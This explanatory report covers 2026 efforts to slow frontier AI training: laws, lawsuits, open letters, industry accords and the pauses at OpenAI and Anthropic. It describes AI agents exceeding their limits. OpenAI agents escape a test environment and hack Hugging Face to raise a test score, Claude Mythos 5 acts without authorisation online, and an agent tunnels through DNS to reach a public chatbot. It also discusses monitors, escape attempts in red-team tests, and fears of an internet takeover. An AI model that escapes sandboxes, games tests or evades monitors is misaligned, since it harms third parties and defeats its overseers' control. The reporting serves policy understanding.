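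The states have moved faster. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

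New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing.

Neither law caps the size of a training run or requires permission to start one. SB 53 restrains training only indirectly, by penalising a company that breaks its own published plan. If a company commits in its plan to stop training when a model reaches some dangerous ability, California can enforce that commitment, but the company writes the plan and can revise it.

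The sponsors of these laws consider them insufficient. In September 2026, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California, including Bores and Wiener, asked the developers to agree on a common pacing framework that outsiders could verify. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

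#### The attempt to override the states

Even these modest laws may not last. Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws through the 2025 budget bill. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* was part of the campaign against the ban, which the Senate removed from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, as Public Citizen describes, and failed again. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order cannot itself repeal them.

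In March 2026, the White House then published a framework asking Congress to override state laws. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker*. Congress had not done so by the midterms, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes the override as still a key dispute between the two sides. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to override state laws without replacing them with federal safeguards. An override would have little effect on training today, since the state laws don't limit it, but it would prevent the states from passing a limit later, and a limit could pass most easily at the state level.

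### Asking a judge to stop training

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current one. Nagle reports in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* that they also want the court to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own. Granting both requests would restrain frontier training more directly than any American law does.

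Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is based on a single California statute, which lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A breach of another law can count as a breach of this statute. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating state policies on safe AI development and unauthorised access to computers. Their main example is from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California law also bars developers from using the defence that the AI acted autonomously, according to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026).

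Much of the evidence of future danger comes from the defendants. The complaint cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. One of the weaker quotations is a 2015 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. A Hawaii resident who used the same remark in an earlier suit against OpenAI admitted that Altman was probably joking.

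The statute lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property, so the nonprofits must first show such a loss. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so this requirement probably won't defeat the suit.

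Persuading a judge to regulate a whole industry will be harder. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the Hawaii case, arguing that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The court had issued no reported ruling by early December. California judges can also decline to use the unfair competition law to settle complex economic policy. A judge who did grant the order would have to define "more capable", which is difficult because the model with the better pretraining result can be the less capable one, as with GPT-4.5 and o3.

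State attorneys general can sue more easily under such laws because they don't need to have lost anything themselves. Several have sued OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes what Florida and a group of eight other states want from the courts. California sued four days after the nonprofits did, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

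| Who sued | When (2026) | Whom | What they want stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June, with a further request in September | OpenAI | New models developed without outside oversight |
| Eight states, separately | 14 October | OpenAI | Self-improving models, unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values |
| Four nonprofits | 12 November | Five companies | Any model more capable than the company's best current one |
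| California | 16 November | OpenAI | Practices the state calls unlawful, including unsafe testing |

Florida's request is still pending. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards. The request may have added to the pressure on the company, but OpenAI's statement doesn't show that the request caused the pause.

California's suit is the most detailed. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each incident as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000. That is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier model, so an injunction would matter far more.

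California also has a financial reason not to press AI companies too hard. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

Other plaintiffs are using the courts to oppose a slowdown. They claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate one, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026). The nonprofits are also suing all four, accusing them of refusing to stop. In November, a federal judge in California refused to let SpaceX's division separate itself from a proposed class action over the companies' collaboration (Mathur-Ashton,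 *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026).

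## AI company leaders and staff ask for a slowdown, and Washington answers

The idea of a coordinated slowdown, which these antitrust plaintiffs object to, came largely from inside the companies. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to help create ways to slow AI down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the slowdown should begin. President Trump called the idea a hoax. But his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and by the end of September six companies had promised the administration that they would have outsiders audit their safety controls.

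### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it, but no leading developer stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense then, because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. He compares safety work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

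A second letter, in October 2025, asked for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity) until it was reliably safe and controllable. Nolan (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* that AI scientists, celebrities, policymakers and religious leaders signed it.

No leading developer's management supported either letter. The 2023 signers asked for the most, since they named the activity to stop, the model size and the length of the pause. The 2026 signers asked for much less, although they were far more powerful.

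### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. On 28 July employees of several rival companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier".

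Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the letter, which is only a few sentences long, in full. The signers say that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control the systems. They also say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

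So the letter asks for the means to slow down, but leaves open whether anyone should use them. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Jason Wolfe, who signed from OpenAI, suggested making a slowdown possible by having companies disclose more about their training runs and internal use of models, and by giving countries a way to check that others were keeping an agreement.

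The signers included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Almost half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. Andrew Trask compared the first evening's totals with LinkedIn staff numbers and found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX's AI division was missing from the list. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August.

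OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their staff were not defying management by signing it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Some of the signers decide what their companies train, unlike Oppenheimer's committee, which could only advise the people who decided on the hydrogen bomb. These signers could have slowed their own work without asking anyone, but they said they would lose too much to competitors.

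Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter played down the danger. Soares argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would kill people, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is vague but thinks a more specific letter would have drawn fewer signatures. People could sign whether they thought a slowdown was urgent, premature or probably unnecessary, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many employees would support a limit on training.

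### Resignations, and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", and said that staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less careful. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that several researchers have left AI companies with similar warnings, though earlier ones mostly criticised OpenAI.

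More unusually, two senior colleagues agreed in public and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

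Coxon urged other researchers to consider what they were helping to build. But resignations slow training only if there are many of them or if they change what the remaining staff are willing to do. Hans Bethe's refusal to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 did not stop the programme, because others were eager to start. Frontier developers pay well and can replace a single researcher.

In an essay published the same week, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules. Two days later, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, said technology companies often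 say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. This is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models helps to build a more capable one.

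The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei thought a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He treated the incident as a warning to the whole industry because models from other companies, including Anthropic, had done similar but less serious things.

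Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as the AI evaluator METR, continuing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how models are trained as well as the finished models.
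2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because agreements between competitors can raise legal problems.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

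Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the bank. He expected laws to take too long, so he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

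Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Evaluators can observe a training run but cannot stop it, so only the second and third steps would directly limit how fast companies train more capable models. Amodei argued that if those steps delayed critically capable models by even a year or two, researchers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk of disaster. On the old question of what to do with that time, he said that today's models, unlike those of 2023, already misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

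Competitors responded within hours. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Musk's first reply was "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that he agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

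They agreed to different things. Altman made a specific promise about evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Doing so would pace releases without slowing training. It would also do little about Amodei's main fears, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

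### The case against slowing down

Trump objected to a slowdown because of China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, and he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. On social media he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The House speaker, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and said "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate. A few days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause".

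The two sides disagree less about China than this suggests. Amodei had not proposed a moratorium. He too wants to keep the American lead, supports controls on chip sales to China, and would slow down only as far as that lead allows. They disagree over whether the United States can risk giving up any of its lead for the sake of safety. Bessent had some evidence for the prediction about China, whose government has rejected any suggestion of a slowdown, as The Straits Times reports. But Washington had rejected the idea too, so Beijing's answer doesn't show how it would respond to a serious American offer. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

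David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies they could slow down on their own. "I support your decision to be responsible," he wrote, but "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He said the call for rules smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established companies obtain regulations that newer rivals struggle to meet. He added that slowing down was in the companies' own interest, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

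Sacks is right that a single company can slow down whenever it likes. But competitors who agree to restrict what they develop risk breaking antitrust law, and several have already been sued for allegedly doing so. The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. A newer company that reached the frontier would have to admit evaluators and observe limits that Anthropic never faced on its way there. But Anthropic also accepted the evaluators before any rival had to, which suggests it wasn't seeking an advantage.

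Trump attacked the companies' motives on opposite grounds, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His criticism conflicts with the claim that the leading companies want rules to protect them from competition, because the same rules could hardly both ruin and protect them.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed the risks as overblown. On 14 September he took a call from Trump on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and Trump told the audience, "It's a hoax." Huang accepts that the models are powerful, and had recently spoken of the arrival of AI that matches humans at most valuable work. Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers use for training, so it would lose sales if they trained less.

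### The June withdrawal

Three months before it refused to slow AI down, the administration took two frontier models out of use. Its AI policy changed repeatedly that spring. Trump first delayed an order that would have set up voluntary reporting of new models, then signed a weaker one that explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

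On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. The company could not check users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

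The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without public comment. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. The legal basis for doing so is uncertain. One question, raised in a Harvard Law Review essay, is whether a company has "exported" anything when a foreigner sends its model a question and gets a reply.

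In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign staff, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. He relaxed the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious use. Fable 5 was back online worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

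The government turned next to OpenAI, whose new model, GPT-5.6, was waiting for approval in late June, as Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Officials had decided that GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those that worried them in Anthropic's models. OpenAI delayed the full release and at first offered the model in restricted tiers. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has since described the government's framework for reviewing models as "voluntary" in name only.

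Both actions concerned who could use a finished model, and neither stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from training another. The June order may have slowed Anthropic's research slightly. Anthropic had said days earlier that Claude was writing most of its code, and the order also barred the company's foreign employees from using the two best versions for about two weeks. There is no public evidence that this delayed a training run.

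Restrictions on release could slow training by reducing the money available for it. A company that can't sell a model loses income it needs for the next one, and investors may pay less for a model that the government can withdraw in an afternoon. Two weeks was probably too short for either effect to matter much, but a delay of several months to every new model would matter more.

### The White House Accord

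On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, "during training and deployment";
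- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is the only government measure that applies to training, but it provides for monitoring and sets no limits. A company may train a model of any size without permission, and an auditor who finds a fault during a training run can report it but can't halt the run.

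Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signers agreed only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the Accord was "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The companies also agreed to meet to set safety standards. That gives them a forum for coordinating, though a voluntary accord can't exempt them from antitrust law.

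The Accord originally had no timetable, but the White House announced one on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee should aim to have met. Meeting these deadlines would show that the companies comply on paper. A better test would be whether any auditor's finding leads a company to change a training run.

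### Speed limits and capability limits

In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and described some voluntary steps by Anthropic. He also outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The last two would go well beyond the Accord because they would restrict the rate of progress.

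On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed instead that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

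A speed limit lets progress continue at a slower rate, however capable models become. A capability limit would let companies advance as fast as they liked until they reached the next threshold, where they would wait until they had made the case that their safeguards were good enough. A capability limit suits safety problems better if they take an unpredictable amount of time to solve, but someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and a company waiting at the threshold has a strong incentive to argue that they are.

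Both kinds need a way to measure capability. OpenAI suggested Pachocki's idea of using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Companies already calculate perplexity from the loss they track during pretraining, and their results are comparable if they all use the same text. It could also give a warning during training, before anyone has tested what the model can do.

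Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, as GPT-4.5 and o3 illustrate. Kaplan also thought that the measure would be easy to game, and that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe because a model rewarded for high scores may learn to cheat. OpenAI's agents, for example, had attacked Hugging Face to improve their score on a test.

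Kaplan's objections leave open what to use instead, a question that matters equally for Amodei's speed limits and OpenAI's thresholds. A mixture of tests would measure more of what models can do, but companies can train for particular tests too, and they would have to keep replacing the tests that models had mastered.

### Two companies deciding whether to slow down

Axios called the companies' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone would be safer slowing down together but whoever slows alone loses. That description also fits a more hopeful situation. Which one the companies are in depends on what each would do if it were sure its rival was slowing down.

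Suppose two equally matched companies each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for the company choosing, counting both profit and safety.

| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

Each company does best if both slow down. But a company should match whatever it is sure its rival will do, because slowing gives it 4 rather than 3 if the rival slows, and racing gives it 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both slowing or both racing can therefore last once both companies expect it.

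Usually the company isn't sure whether its rival will slow. If the chance is *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be greater than two thirds. A company that thinks its rival is more likely than not to slow, say 60% likely, should still race.

In a true prisoner's dilemma, racing while the rival slows has the highest payoff. This would be the case if the 3 in the table were 5 and the other payoffs stayed the same. Racing would then be worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and slowing would still be worth 4*p*. Slowing would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability, so even a company certain that its rival will slow does better by racing. Only a change in the payoffs, not more trust, would make slowing worthwhile. For example, a penalty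 of 1.5 for racing would lower the 5 to 3.5 and the 2 to 0.5, and slowing would then be better whenever *p* was above one half.

Which table is more accurate depends on how companies weigh profit against danger. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A company that raced alone might hope for even more. The prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Executives who believe that warning should see much less value in winning, so the first table may describe them well, though their investors may be closer to the second.

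The example also shows why endorsements aren't enough. In the first table, a company that has decided to race gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival slows, so it has a reason to promise to slow even if it doesn't intend to. Embedded evaluators could make the promise more believable by letting the rival see whether the company is keeping it. In the second table, evaluators would help only if being caught led to a penalty.

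The liability Sacks describes could change the payoffs. If a company that slows alone avoids ruinous lawsuits, it might get 1 instead of 0. In the first table, that would lower the required chance from two thirds to one half.

More rivals make slowing harder. Five companies could afford to train frontier models in mid-2026, so each had four rivals. If one rival that doesn't slow is enough to spoil the benefit, all four must slow. If each independently has a 90% chance of slowing, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In practice, companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and one that visibly slowed could persuade others to follow. Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow would make others less likely to do so.

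## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their training before Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and neither had assurance that its rivals would do the same. OpenAI paused again later that month, and Anthropic then delayed its next pretraining run. Both companies kept releasing new models in the meantime.

| Company | When in 2026 | What stopped | For how long |
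|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summer, disclosed 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic | Summer, disclosed around 1 September | Some reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
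| Anthropic | From November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI in August

OpenAI took its first measures after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters on any task that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then reviewed each task separately before letting it resume.

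OpenAI was also worried about Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* explains. The company stopped all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

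OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development at this level. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any development over safety. Anthropic dropped a similar commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described the pause as upcoming, but OpenAI wrote about it in the past tense. During the pause, OpenAI attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses and began monitoring more of what its models did. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra. Smaller runs continued, partly to gather evidence that the large one would be safe.

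OpenAI did not say when it would start the large run. Ten days later it began training a more powerful model, but it is unclear whether this was that run. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September OpenAI was releasing Astra to customers as GPT-6 Astra, about a month after first warning about it.

The new monitoring will use some of OpenAI's computing power long after the pause. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. If both draw on a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI can do about 17% less of the monitored work. Reinforcement learning is especially affected because the model has to make a huge number of attempts at each kind of task.

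### Anthropic's summer halt

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after seeing evidence that they were real.

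The exact dates of the pauses are unclear. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) describes a freeze on some reinforcement learning environments and a pause in non-essential training, which suggests that essential training continued. By the time Anthropic disclosed the halt, it had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also built a system that blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape a test and alerts a person.

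Qianlong also presents the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security work as a response to the break-ins. But Nolan reports that the transfers started in April, three months before the break-ins became public, so Anthropic probably had other reasons to begin them.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's second pause began with a fairly minor incident on 20 September. During training, an agent had to identify the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a way to reach the internet through the domain name system, which computers use to look up website addresses, and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent tested the route by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions.

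OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They took about two and a half hours to do so.

The agent did little harm, but OpenAI's argument that the run was safe had relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet. The company therefore stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. It abandoned the original run and planned to start a new one with more safety training. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer service kept working.

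During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before resuming. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models restarted on 1 October.

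OpenAI alone decided to restart training. In a review earlier that year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in its systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Anthropic postpones a pretraining run

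On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft, since anyone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), small-scale research continues, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

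Anthropic had mentioned the delay to investors a month earlier, in its share prospectus of 26 October. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that the prospectus described a recent decision to put off pretraining for more than a month. A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so this is good evidence that Anthropic changed its plan. But outsiders never saw the original November date and can't tell whether the run would have been ready by then.

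One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that the pause was just a gap between training runs. Anthropic might have recently finished pretraining one generation of models and still have had plenty of later work to do on them. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Both could be partly right, because a genuine pause would still be less disruptive during a lull.

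Anthropic has also held back general release of some newer models until it can better detect misuse, but that affects customers rather than training.

### Staff transfers and the 14-day wait

In the months before Amodei's announcement, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models. It is moving more than 100 others. These transfers could slow progress for longer than the late start does, because those people would otherwise be improving the methods for every later model. OpenAI also diverted engineers. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a push on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

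Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The wait interrupts recursive self-improvement by giving people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The same law would make companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model, and would let the government block a run that posed an unacceptable risk.

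Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so the company loses only the extra help the new one would have given. That loss is small if the two models are similar, but it recurs with every new model. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used a computer model to estimate the combined effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland projects that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait would delay it by about two months. These are middle values from very wide ranges, and the two-month estimate assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

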